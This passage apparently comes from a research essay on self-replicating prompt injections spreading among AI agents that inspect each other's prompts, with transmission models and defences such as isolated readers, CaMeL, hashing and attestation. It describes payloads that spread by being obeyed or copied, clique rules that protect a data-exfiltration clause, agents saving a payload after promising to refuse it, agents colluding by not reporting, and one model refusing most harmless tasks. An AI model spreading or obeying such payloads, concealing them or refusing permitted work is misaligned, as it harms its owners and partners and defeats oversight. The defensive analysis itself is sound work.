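| Ben's agent obeys the text and re-discloses it | Swindler 5, Ben 0 | Ben 5, Chloe 0 |

In the second row, the damage depends on how many partners the swindler's agent meets. With ten partners, the swindler gains 20 points and the partners lose 30 between them. The losses end when someone removes the swindler's agent, and the reproduction number R is zero.

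In the third row, Chloe loses 3 points to a text whose author her agent never met, and her agent may then show the text to its next partner. The swindler earns no points from that meeting, so they would need another reason to spread the text, such as a further instruction in the payload. Ben's agent earns more than it would have in the second row, so an owner who looks only at the score has less reason to suspect anything.

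The open-source games that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran already had a loop of this kind, since each player read its rival's latest program before rewriting its own. Cooperative players occasionally copied the rival's core logic, so what a player read did influence the program it disclosed next. But the players were copying useful logic rather than obeying an instruction, and with two players the logic could only return to the player it came from.

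The condition also depends on what agents disclose. If they show only a fixed prompt that their developer wrote, a payload stored in an agent's memory never reaches its partners. But that kind of disclosure is of little use for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues proved that information about a partner doesn't help if the partner can change its behaviour without changing what others see, and an agent's memory and instruction files can change its behaviour a great deal. A disclosure that partners can rely on would have to include the memory and instruction files, which are also the files a payload is most likely to infect.

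### When the reader edits its own files

The reader can meet the re-disclosure condition most directly by copying the payload into its own instruction file or memory, which its next partner then inspects.

The closest recorded case to this is a conversation in the *Mind Viruses* experiments in which an infected agent openly offered its partner the cryptocurrency payload. The full transcript, published by Papadopoulos and colleagues, shows that the partner said in advance that it would refuse anything deceptive or manipulative. It saved the text anyway, with a note about choosing to pass it on.

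This was effectively disclosure of an instruction file, and the openness seems to have helped the payload spread. Unlike in mutual inspection, the infected agent started the conversation about the text, and no deal depended on what the partner found.

Inspection could also remove a step at which payloads often fail without it. In the file-sharing simulations, an assistant had to rewrite the payload twice at each hop, first to save it to memory and then to write the next document. The second rewrite often failed. In the main tests of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, infected assistants reproduced the attacker's goal in 69 percent of the files they wrote and the exact instruction in 55 percent. The rates were about half as high for GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6. Under mutual inspection, the scaffold could send the instruction file itself, so the agent wouldn't have to write the payload out again.

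If a working copy of the prompt survives each rewrite 70 percent of the time, a hop with two rewrites succeeds 49 percent of the time, and about 6 percent of chains last four hops. With one rewrite per hop, 24 percent of chains last that long. These figures are only illustrative. The advantage of having one fewer rewrite disappears if the model types out its prompt from its context, as Claude Code did, because it can then leave things out.

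Many agents can't edit their prompts, which limits how far a payload can spread. For example, a company may give its customer-service agent no permission to change its prompt. Such an agent could still obey a hostile prompt and lose a deal, but it couldn't infect other agents by this route if its memory were also fixed or kept private. If most agents that inspect each other were of this kind, payloads in instruction files would hardly spread. This limit applies much less to personal agents such as OpenClaw, which edit their own files by design. An agent that learns from experience needs some text that it can change, and its partners have reason to ask what that text contains.

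### Quotations, summaries and recommendations

An agent with a fixed prompt can still write about what it has read. After inspecting a partner, it might record the reasons for its decision, send its owner a summary or give other agents a reference. Any of these could include a passage from the partner's prompt. If later partners read these records, the passage can spread without changing any agent's prompt.

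No one has tested whether a self-replicating prompt can spread through records of inspections. The nearest evidence is an experiment in *Share-Borne AI Virus* in which assistants, all running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to carry the payload without help from the attacker's server. The attacker's document infected at least one assistant in 38 percent of runs. The payload completed a first hop in 30 percent of runs, a second in 12 percent and a third in 5 percent.

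The payload completed at least one hop in five of the ten runs set in healthcare operations, but in only one of the ten set in personal productivity. With so few runs, the real difference could be much smaller. The researchers link the difference to the structured briefings that healthcare staff hand to one another, where the payload fit naturally. An inspection record would probably look more like such a briefing than like a personal note.

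A recommendation can spread a payload without containing any of it. If Ben's agent tells Chloe's that a partner is trustworthy, Chloe's agent may inspect that partner and read the original text. As with AgentWorm's web and skill routes, the payload doesn't decay, but the spread depends on a source that someone can take down. A source that stays up can cause many infections. In one large simulation, a single file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and 22 of the run's 30 infections could be traced to it. A public directory of agents' prompts could give one infected prompt a similar reach.

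Differences between scaffolds should interrupt many of these chains. One agent keeps its rules in AGENTS.md, another in a database, and a third has no permanent memory. A text that works on one model may also fail on the next. The file-sharing study is not evidence against this, because all the assistants in a simulation used the same model and scaffold, and the researchers developed a separate attack for each model.

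However, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* reports a payload that crossed from one framework to another without adaptation, so variety among frameworks is not a complete barrier. Mutual inspection might also reduce that variety, because agents can compare prompts more easily if everyone discloses them in the same format. With a standard format, an attacker would know in advance how every reader will receive the text.

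### A rule that pays its carriers

Both routes described so far require a reader to obey an instruction that its owner never gave it. An agent might also copy part of a partner's prompt because that part is useful to it.

The clique program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, shows how mutual inspection could spread a self-replicating prompt. A clause in the prompt could tell an agent to cooperate with agents that carry the same clause and defect against all others. Suppose a share x of a large population carries the clause, all other agents always defect, and agents meet at random.

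1. A carrier meets another carrier with probability x. Both cooperate, and each gets 3.
2. A carrier meets a non-carrier with probability 1 − x. Both defect, and each gets 1.
3. A carrier's average is therefore 3x + (1 − x), or 1 + 2x.
4. A non-carrier gets 1 in every meeting, because everyone defects against it.

If 30 percent of agents carry the rule, carriers average 1.6 points and the others average 1. Copying the rule raises an agent's average score whenever x is above zero.

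Biologists call this pattern a green beard. The term is Richard Dawkins's name for a gene W. D. Hamilton imagined, which gives its carriers a visible sign and makes them help others who have the sign.

The advantage depends on what the rest of the population does:

| What the non-carriers do | Carriers' average | Non-carriers' average | Copying the rule pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 + 2x | 1 | When x is above 0 |
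| Cooperate with each other, defect against carriers | 1 + 2x | 3 − 2x | When x is above one half |
| Always cooperate | 5 − 2x | 3 − 3x | Always |

In the second row, non-carriers get 3 from each other and 1 from carriers, which averages 3 − 2x. Carriers then average less than non-carriers until half the population has the rule. If 30 percent have it, carriers still average 1.6, but non-carriers average 2.4.

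That case is probably the most realistic if agents can judge a partner by its likely behaviour. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, a program that cooperates only when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate usually ended up sharing the population with two others, one that always cooperates and one that plays a version of tit for tat. All three earned the same because every pair cooperated, and none had to copy another's text. A copying rule is most useful where agents have no better way to decide whom to trust.

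The rule also spreads slowly while it is rare. Under the replicator dynamics that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used, the carriers' share of the population, x, grows at a rate of 2x²(1 − x) if everyone else defects. The rule therefore takes about ten times as long to reach half the population from 1 percent as from 10 percent. An ordinary infection would take only about twice as long, since it multiplies at a steady rate while it is rare. A few scattered carriers therefore pose little danger. But if carriers mostly meet each other, for instance on one trading platform, their share there could be high even if the rule is rare everywhere else.

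### What travels with the rule

A clique rule that compares whole prompts also protects anything else in them. Suppose the prompt has a second clause telling its carriers to send a record of every deal to an outside address. An agent that copies the rule but omits this clause no longer matches the others, so they defect against it.

The clause can spread even if it harms the agents that carry it. If it takes c points from each carrier per meeting and non-carriers always defect, carriers average 1 + 2x − c. An agent still gains by copying the clause as long as c is less than 2x. For example, a clause that takes half a point is worth accepting once more than a quarter of the population has it. When everyone has it, an agent that deletes it drops from 3 − c points to 1, so no one gains by deleting it alone unless the clause takes more than 2 points per meeting. The unfair deals in Tennenholtz's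 theory are stable for the same reason.

The extra clause loses this protection if the agents compare only the rule itself. An agent can then delete the clause, keep its partners' cooperation and save c points per meeting. The version without the clause earns more, so it should replace the other.

This arithmetic follows from the assumptions, but it is an inference that real agents would copy a partner's rule because it is successful. In replicator dynamics, successful types become more common by assumption, and the imitation in the open-source games shows only that language models sometimes copy a rival's logic. Some models would probably object to the copying, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the *Mind Viruses* tests.

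Fixed prompts protect less against this than against an infected instruction file, because an owner who notices that agents carrying the rule get better deals can add it by hand. Training models to resist injections may not help much either, since the text doesn't need to instruct its reader.

False disclosure would undermine the rule. An agent that shows the rule but doesn't follow it can defect against carriers and get 5 points each time. As such impostors multiply, carrying the rule stops being an advantage, although the impostors still display the text to everyone they meet. So both the rule's long-run advantage and cooperation through inspection depend on agents being able to trust what they are shown.

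### Readers, adoption and time

When a payload spreads by getting its readers to obey it, a simple formula gives its reproduction number:

R = readers per day × chance of adoption × days the text persists

Adoption here means that a reader obeys the text and includes it in something the reader later discloses. The formula doesn't suit a rule that benefits the agents that carry it, because the incentive to copy such a rule changes as it spreads.

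Suppose four clean agents inspect an infected agent each day, each has a 5 percent chance of adopting the text, and the text persists for ten days. R is then 4 × 0.05 × 10, or 2, and an outbreak can grow. No one has measured any of these quantities for mutual inspection, so the figures in this table are illustrative:

| Situation | Readers per day | Chance of adoption | Days | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
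| Starting example | 4 | 5% | 10 | 2 |
| Owners restore the prompt daily | 4 | 5% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Models resist ten times as well | 4 | 0.5% | 10 | 0.2 |
| The text works on only 40 percent of scaffolds | 4 | 2% | 10 | 0.8 |
| Busy agents, with prompts restored daily | 40 | 5% | 1 | 2 |

Restoring a prompt means replacing it with a clean copy, which takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to recognise the payload. The clean copy has to cover everything the agent discloses, including its memory, so a restored agent loses whatever it learned that day. It could also catch the text again from its next infected partner. *Share-Borne AI Virus* points out a similar problem with wiping an assistant's memory, which doesn't end an outbreak while infected files are still in circulation because the next one can reinfect the assistant. With an R of 0.2, such reinfections would soon die out unless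 the attacker's own agent kept introducing the text.

The last row shows the limits of daily restoring, because an agent that sells to the public might show its prompt to dozens of others before the day ends.

Strong models could resist injections well enough to keep a self-replicating prompt from spreading. With four readers a day for ten days, the outbreak dies out if fewer than 2.5 percent of readers adopt the text. Reported success rates for ordinary indirect injections against GPT-5.6 averaged between about 3 and 4 percent. Adoption should be rarer, since a reader that obeys an injection may still not write it into anything it discloses. Current models may already be below the threshold in this example.

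However, an attacker who keeps trying can overcome a model's early resistance. Researchers testing the file-sharing attack stopped after 571 trials against Grok 4.6 because of the cost, when the attack was reaching a second assistant about a fifth of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna had looked similarly resistant at that stage, but they kept going and had an attack that spread after 4,002 trials. They conclude that stronger models make a working attack more expensive but may not prevent one. The attack on Luna used a server to repair its copies, so a text that had to survive inspection without that help might take even more work to develop.

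The formula also assumes that each reading involves a different agent. If the same four partners inspect the infected agent every day, and each reading carries a fresh 5 percent risk, the agent infects about 1.6 of them in ten days instead of 2. If a partner that has resisted once always resists, the figure is only 0.2. The prompt therefore spreads less among agents that deal repeatedly with the same partners than among agents that meet strangers on an open market.

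### When inspection exposes the infection

Every partner can see a payload in a disclosed prompt, and any of them might report it, whereas a payload hidden in a private memory may go unnoticed for weeks. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list this kind of openness among the advantages of games with visible source code, because regulators and security teams can examine the strategies too.

Reports can be very effective. Take the starting example again, with 40 readings over ten days and a 5 percent chance of adoption at each. Suppose each reader also has some chance d of reporting the text, and the owner removes it as soon as the first report arrives. A reader can adopt the text only if no earlier reader has reported it. Adding up the chances over all 40 readings gives:

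R = 0.05 × (1 − (1 − d)⁴⁰) / d

| Share of readers that report the text | R |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| 2% | 1.4 |
| 5% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 0.5 |

R is less than the chance of adoption divided by the chance of a report, however many readings there are. If readers are at least as likely to report a payload as to adopt it, the outbreak dies out, even if the infected agent is popular and would otherwise have kept the text for months. Mutual inspection could then make a population of agents safer, since it might also expose payloads that arrived by email or in a skill.

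Agents in the *Mind Viruses* tests reacted this way to messages, and some talked infected partners into removing the payload. After one such conversation, published by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the formerly infected agent wrote itself a note in SOUL.md about how the payload had worked and which agent had caught it. It also advised itself to consult others when in doubt and not to follow instructions from the file blindly. No one has tested whether agents react to disclosed prompts as they did to these messages.

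A payload can spread through mutual inspection only if an infected agent includes it in the prompt it shows its partners, so it can't avoid detection simply by staying hidden. It can still look like an ordinary working rule, as the file-deleting payload in the *Mind Viruses* tests did. An infected agent could also show auditors a clean prompt and its partners the infected one, so reports from partners could reveal a payload that a scheduled audit would miss.

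Someone also has to act on a report. An agent that finds a suspicious clause may have no way to reach its partner's owner, and the partner is infected. Agents may also have reasons not to report. A carrier of a clique rule gains nothing by reporting a clause that brings it 3 points per meeting instead of 1. Its silence would be an example of the collusion that Duclaux and colleagues worry about.

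## Ways to inspect a partner without obeying its text

A report about a payload helps only after some agent has read the payload. Developers could also change how agents read each other's prompts. They can judge such a design by whether it keeps a partner's text out of everything the reader later discloses, whether it stops a hostile prompt from winning undeserved cooperation, and how much useful information about an honest partner it loses.

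### A reader that can only answer yes or no

Suppose Ben's agent needs to predict whether Chloe's agent will keep a bargain. Ben's scaffold never shows Chloe's disclosed prompt to Ben's agent. It gives the prompt to a second model, which has no tools or memory, and has that model answer whether an agent running on the prompt would cooperate with Ben's. An ordinary program passes the answer to Ben's agent only if it is exactly "yes" or "no". The program deletes any other answer and counts it as "no".

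A payload may take over the isolated reader completely, but the reader can't do anything except answer. The text itself can't get through in the answer:

1. A verdict with two possible values carries at most one bit of information.
2. English carries roughly one bit per character, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before them. A 200-word payload has about 1,000 characters, so it holds about 1,000 bits.
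3. One bit can only tell two texts apart. To write out the payload, Ben's agent would have to single it out from about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, a number with 302 digits.

This works only if Ben's agent sees nothing but the reader's verdict. It fails if the agent can also see the reader's explanation, or an error message that quotes the prompt. It also fails if one of the agent's files already contains a payload that activates on a signal, because a one-bit verdict can be that signal. And if the two agents later negotiate in prose, a hostile partner can put the payload in its first message.

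An isolated reader also doesn't stop a clique rule that benefits its carriers, because one bit is enough to report whether a partner carries the rule. Ben's agent can't learn the rule's wording from that verdict, but Ben can still add the rule by hand.

### Longer forms

A single "yes" doesn't show why a partner would cooperate, or on what terms. The reader could instead fill in a form with four yes-or-no questions, one choice from a list of eight and one score from 0 to 10. The completed form would hold about 10.5 bits (4 + 3 + 3.5), still only about 1 percent of the payload.

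*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested forms like this on three tasks. The isolated model could return only numbers, true-or-false answers and choices from a fixed list. It turned each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10 for the shopping agent, emails into a list of time slots for the calendar agent, and a bug report into categories, file numbers and line numbers for the bug-fixing agent.

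| Task | Successful attacks, ordinary agent | Successful attacks, with forms | Tasks completed, ordinary agent | Tasks completed, with forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Scheduling | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixing bugs | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

Using the form didn't hurt results when a few facts were enough to decide, but it hurt them considerably when the details of the text mattered. A form could probably describe a prompt that always returns cooperation for cooperation, but it could miss important details of a prompt with unusual exceptions, as it could with a bug report.

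Jacob and colleagues argue that a number can't contain an instruction. Strictly speaking, a long enough number can encode any text, though a program would have to decode the text before it could do harm. Limiting each number to a small range removes the problem. The researchers already limit the length of lists for a similar reason.

### When the verdict is wrong

A hostile prompt can still subvert the inspection by getting the inspecting model to answer "yes". No published experiment appears to have measured how often this happens when a model inspects another agent's prompt. The closest measurements come from scientific publishing, where some authors have hidden instructions in their papers for reviewers who use language models.

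*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested 12 models as reviewers. With the Gemini models and GPT-4o-mini, hidden text raised 65 to 76 percent of low-scoring papers above the acceptance threshold. The GPT-5 models were much more resistant. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, reports that very simple instructions produced acceptance rates of up to 100 percent, but many of the models accepted more than 95 percent of papers anyway.

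A second judge that never sees the original text may help a little. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), hidden text strongly influenced the reviews from every system tested, but on one measure, one system's scores changed only slightly. This may be because the model that wrote its final review had not received the hidden text.

A simple model can show how often a reader can be wrong before cheating becomes the better strategy. It uses the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and assumes that both agents defect if the reader rejects a prompt. The reader approves honest prompts with probability a and hostile ones with probability e.

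- An honest agent averages 3a + (1 − a), or 1 + 2a.
- A cheat averages 5e + (1 − e), or 1 + 4e.

Cheating therefore works better than honesty when e is more than half of a. A reader that approves every honest prompt can approve up to half of the hostile ones before cheating becomes the better strategy. If it approves only 80 percent of honest prompts, the limit falls to 40 percent. Several of the models in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* would exceed this limit if they judged prompts as badly as they judged papers.

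A false "yes" can also spread without the payload, if other agents rely on Ben's agent's recommendation.

### Separating planning from reading

The isolated reader is a strict form of a design that Willison proposed for email assistants in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model has the tools and plans the work, while a quarantined model without tools reads whatever strangers have written. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them. When the quarantined model summarizes an email, the controller stores the summary and tells the privileged model only the name it is stored under. The privileged model can use that name to have the controller display the summary, so it never has to read the text itself.

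Willison allows the privileged model to receive an answer from a fixed set of categories if the controller has checked it. He warns against feeding one model's free text to another, because the text could carry the original injection or a modified version of it. He calls his solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design and built a system called CaMeL (2025) to close it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) illustrates the gap with the example of a request to send Bob a document. The quarantined model has to find Bob's address in some meeting notes, and an instruction hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The document then goes to the attacker, even though the plan hasn't changed.

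In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program before any model reads the notes. A special interpreter then runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each action, the interpreter checks these records against a set of rules. For example, it might send an email to a known address but ask the user before sending one to an unknown address.

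Such rules could limit the harm from a false "yes". For example, an owner could let an agent rely on a verdict about a stranger's prompt for a small trade but not for a payment to a new account.

### What the separation costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks, while keeping task performance comparable. Performance dropped more in later tests. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The usual cause was that a plan written in advance can't include steps that the agent learns it needs only by reading the data.

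In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate of the defences compared, at 2.5 percent, against 17.5 percent without a defence. However, it completed only 27.5 percent of tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to look for and remove injections, let through 7.5 percent of attacks and completed 90 percent of tasks. All these figures are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 test cases, so CaMeL's 2.5 percent may be a single successful attack.

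*CapLite* (2026) shows the same trade-off within one system designed for small models. The full system completed about a quarter of the harmless tasks. Removing the part that keeps observed text out of sensitive settings, such as a recipient's address, raised that share by 5.6 percentage points but let 106 of 7,432 attacks succeed.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because the planner can't see what the screen shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner prepared steps for many possible screens, and a quarantined model chose among them by answering yes-or-no questions. Of the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without protection, the protected agent completed 28 percent on the first attempt and 57 percent when given five attempts at each. An attacker could not add steps to the plan but could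 still cause a false answer that led the agent to take a harmful step already in it. Asking a second model to confirm the answer didn't reliably prevent this.

Later designs for such agents restrict the answers further. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes one that allows only true-or-false answers, numbers, dates and choices from a list. The paper's own system lists what an agent may see rather than what to hide, so if someone forgets a rule, the system hides too much instead of letting an injection in.

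### Text that gains trust on the way

CaMeL protects a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting every agent separately doesn't protect the group. In their example, one agent fetches a database of job applicants, a second summarizes it, and a third sends the summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database can't affect the first two agents' plans. But the second agent includes the summary in its request to the third, which treats the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent then emails the applicants' details to the attacker as well as sending the summary to the colleague.

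The researchers call this boundary laundering. Their remedy is to give each request two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and to have the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on data from a tool. They ran 949 attack tests on each of five models:

| Protection | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with two channels | 0.0% |

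The second channel lowered task completion by only another 3.2 points on average. But this solution depends on a hierarchy in which every agent except the first takes orders from exactly one other. When partners inspect each other, neither has the authority to instruct the other, and Peters-Gill and colleagues leave that case open. Their principle that text should not become more trusted by passing from one agent to another would still apply, and would mean treating everything in a disclosed prompt as data.

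### Fingerprints and attested copies

Agents can also compare prompts by their hashes, without having a language model read them. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text. Identical texts have the same hash, and changing even one character almost certainly changes it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes checking an agent's system prompt this way just before the model runs, and refusing to run the agent if the hash doesn't match the approved one. The current system doesn't repeat the check for agents that a request reaches later, including those in other organizations.

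A hash can't pass on a payload, and a hostile prompt can win cooperation only if someone has approved that prompt. But hashes have the same weakness as the clique program, which defects against a partner whose code has one extra space. The problem is worse for agents that learn, because a hash that covers an agent's memory stops matching once the memory changes, while one that leaves the memory out misses any payload stored there.

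Like a clique rule, a list of approved hashes rewards copying, and the copies would include any harmful clause the approver missed.

Remote attestation can prove that an agent runs on the prompt it shows, which a hash alone can't do. Some processors have a protected area that signs a statement of which code it is running, and anyone can check the signature. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes a system whose agents include a fingerprint of their whole software configuration in their messages, so partners can check it before working with them.

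Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used attestation to prove that an OpenClaw agent's answers had passed through a particular safety filter, without revealing the agent. The check detected a changed line in the filter in all 10 trials and a changed answer in all 100. Answers took about a third longer, and the server cost 18 times as much per hour. The researchers warn that this does not prove the agent is safe, because the filter makes mistakes and a dishonest developer can look for ways around it.

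Attestation can therefore detect when a partner shows one prompt and runs on another, which an isolated reader can't do. It doesn't show whether the prompt is good, so a reader still has to judge that.

### Programs and proofs instead of prose

Two agents could leave a decision to short formal programs and show each other only those programs. A checker that looks for a proof of how the other program will behave, as FairBot does, can't copy or obey a payload. It also can't wrongly approve a program, within the rules its proofs cover.

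The program would have to cover everything that matters to the deal, which is easy for a choice between cooperating and defecting but much harder for a promise to "deliver good work". Before having a language model read the program, a developer would also need to remove its comments and replace its names and quoted text.

A partner might prove something about one program and then run another. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a zero-knowledge proof can show that code has a property without revealing the code, but can't show that the partner is running that code. Attestation would be needed to show this.

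### Files the agent can't change

A simpler measure lets the agent read its partner's text as usual but prevents it from editing its own instruction files. A sandbox that did this reduced AgentWorm's success rate to zero. When agents inspect each other, the protection would have to cover everything an agent discloses, including its memory.

The agent would still read its partner's full prompt, so it would lose no information about the partner. But it could still be cheated or pass the payload on in a message, and it couldn't record what it had learned in any text that it shows to partners. Owners could approve changes to that text, but OpenClaw's users had already shown that people quickly tire of approving things.

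### One inspector for everyone

If 1,000 agents all inspect each other, they make 999,000 readings. A shared inspector that reads each prompt once and publishes a verdict makes only 1,000, and the agents don't have to read each other's text.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model could play this part. In its simplest example, two people want to know which of them is richer without revealing what they own. They agree on a model, a prompt, the kind of input the model accepts and the two answers it may give. The model receives both amounts, answers "first" or "second", and keeps nothing. For mutual inspection, the inputs would be two prompts and the answers would be "cooperate" or "defect", so companies could keep their prompts secret from each other. *Trusted Model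 Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system of this general kind built in protected hardware.

The guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, as Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge, because they rest on the model's judgment. Everyone can verify an open model, but an attacker can also practise attacks on a private copy.

A shared inspector also concentrates mistakes. Suppose a reader wrongly approves a hostile prompt 20 percent of the time. An agent running the prompt can cheat about a fifth of its partners if they read it independently, but either all or none of them if they rely on one inspector. An attacker who can submit ten different versions to that inspector has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one approved. Requiring three inspectors to agree would cut wrong approvals to 0.8 percent if their mistakes were independent, but models often share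 weaknesses. Agents that inspect prompts themselves have much the same problem if they all use the same model to do it.

The inspector can tie its verdict to the hash of the prompt it read, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* suggests for audits of private code. Partners then use attestation to check that the agent still runs on that prompt. Any change to the prompt requires a new inspection, so an agent that learns every day would need daily inspections.

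An intermediary can also remove the need to read a partner's text. *CoopEval* (2026) had language models design binding contracts, as well as mediators that move for any player who hands over the decision. But in two of its four games, no mediator could make cooperation the safest choice regardless of what the other player did.

### What training adds

Every design here that uses a language model works better if the model is more resistant to injections. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested models without CaMeL, injections succeeded in 36.1 percent of attempts on GPT-4.1, 24.6 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5 percent on Claude Fable 5 and none on GPT-5.5. The researchers don't take the GPT-5.5 result as proof of immunity, since participants in a large public competition found successful attacks on every leading model tested. Defences also often do worse against attackers who adapt to them.

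None of the 949 attempts against GPT-5.5 succeeded, so the true success rate of these particular attacks is probably below 0.4 percent. That is far below the 2.5 percent a self-replicating prompt needs to keep spreading when four agents a day read it for ten days.

Training a model to ignore instructions in data doesn't always help. In *The Devil is in the Context*, a model trained to do this with a method called SecAlign did no better than an ordinary one. OpenAI has achieved larger gains by training against GPT-Red, by its own measurements.

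Training is most useful for reducing false verdicts, which isolation does not address. But it teaches a model to ignore instructions, and a hostile prompt can mislead a reader without giving any, for example by burying an exception among many ordinary rules. Jacob and colleagues likewise say that their forms do not prevent deception. A suspicious model may also reject honest partners. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, perhaps because the tasks resembled attacks.

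An isolated reader that uses a short form, runs on a resistant model, and checks an attested prompt would cover most of the gaps that each measure leaves on its own. No one has tested this combination on agents that inspect each other.

| Design | Does it stop copying? | Does it stop undeserved cooperation? | What information does it lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated reader, yes or no | Yes, through the verdict | No | Everything but the verdict |
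| Isolated reader, short form | Yes, if every field is limited | No | Whatever the form leaves out |
| CaMeL with two channels | Yes in a hierarchy; untested between equals | No, but rules can limit the loss | Details that would have changed the plan |
| Matching hashes | Yes, but it rewards adopting approved text | Yes, if the approved prompt is sound | Any partner whose text differs |
| Attestation alone | No | Only when the cheat shows a false prompt | None |
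| Formal programs and proofs | Yes, if no language model reads them | Yes, for what the program covers | Whatever the program can't express |
| Write-protected files | Only copies stored in those files | No | None about the partner, but the agent learns less |
| Shared inspector, fixed verdict | Yes, through the verdict | No, and one mistake affects everyone | Everything but the verdict |
| Trained resistance | Partly | Partly | Honest partners that look suspicious |
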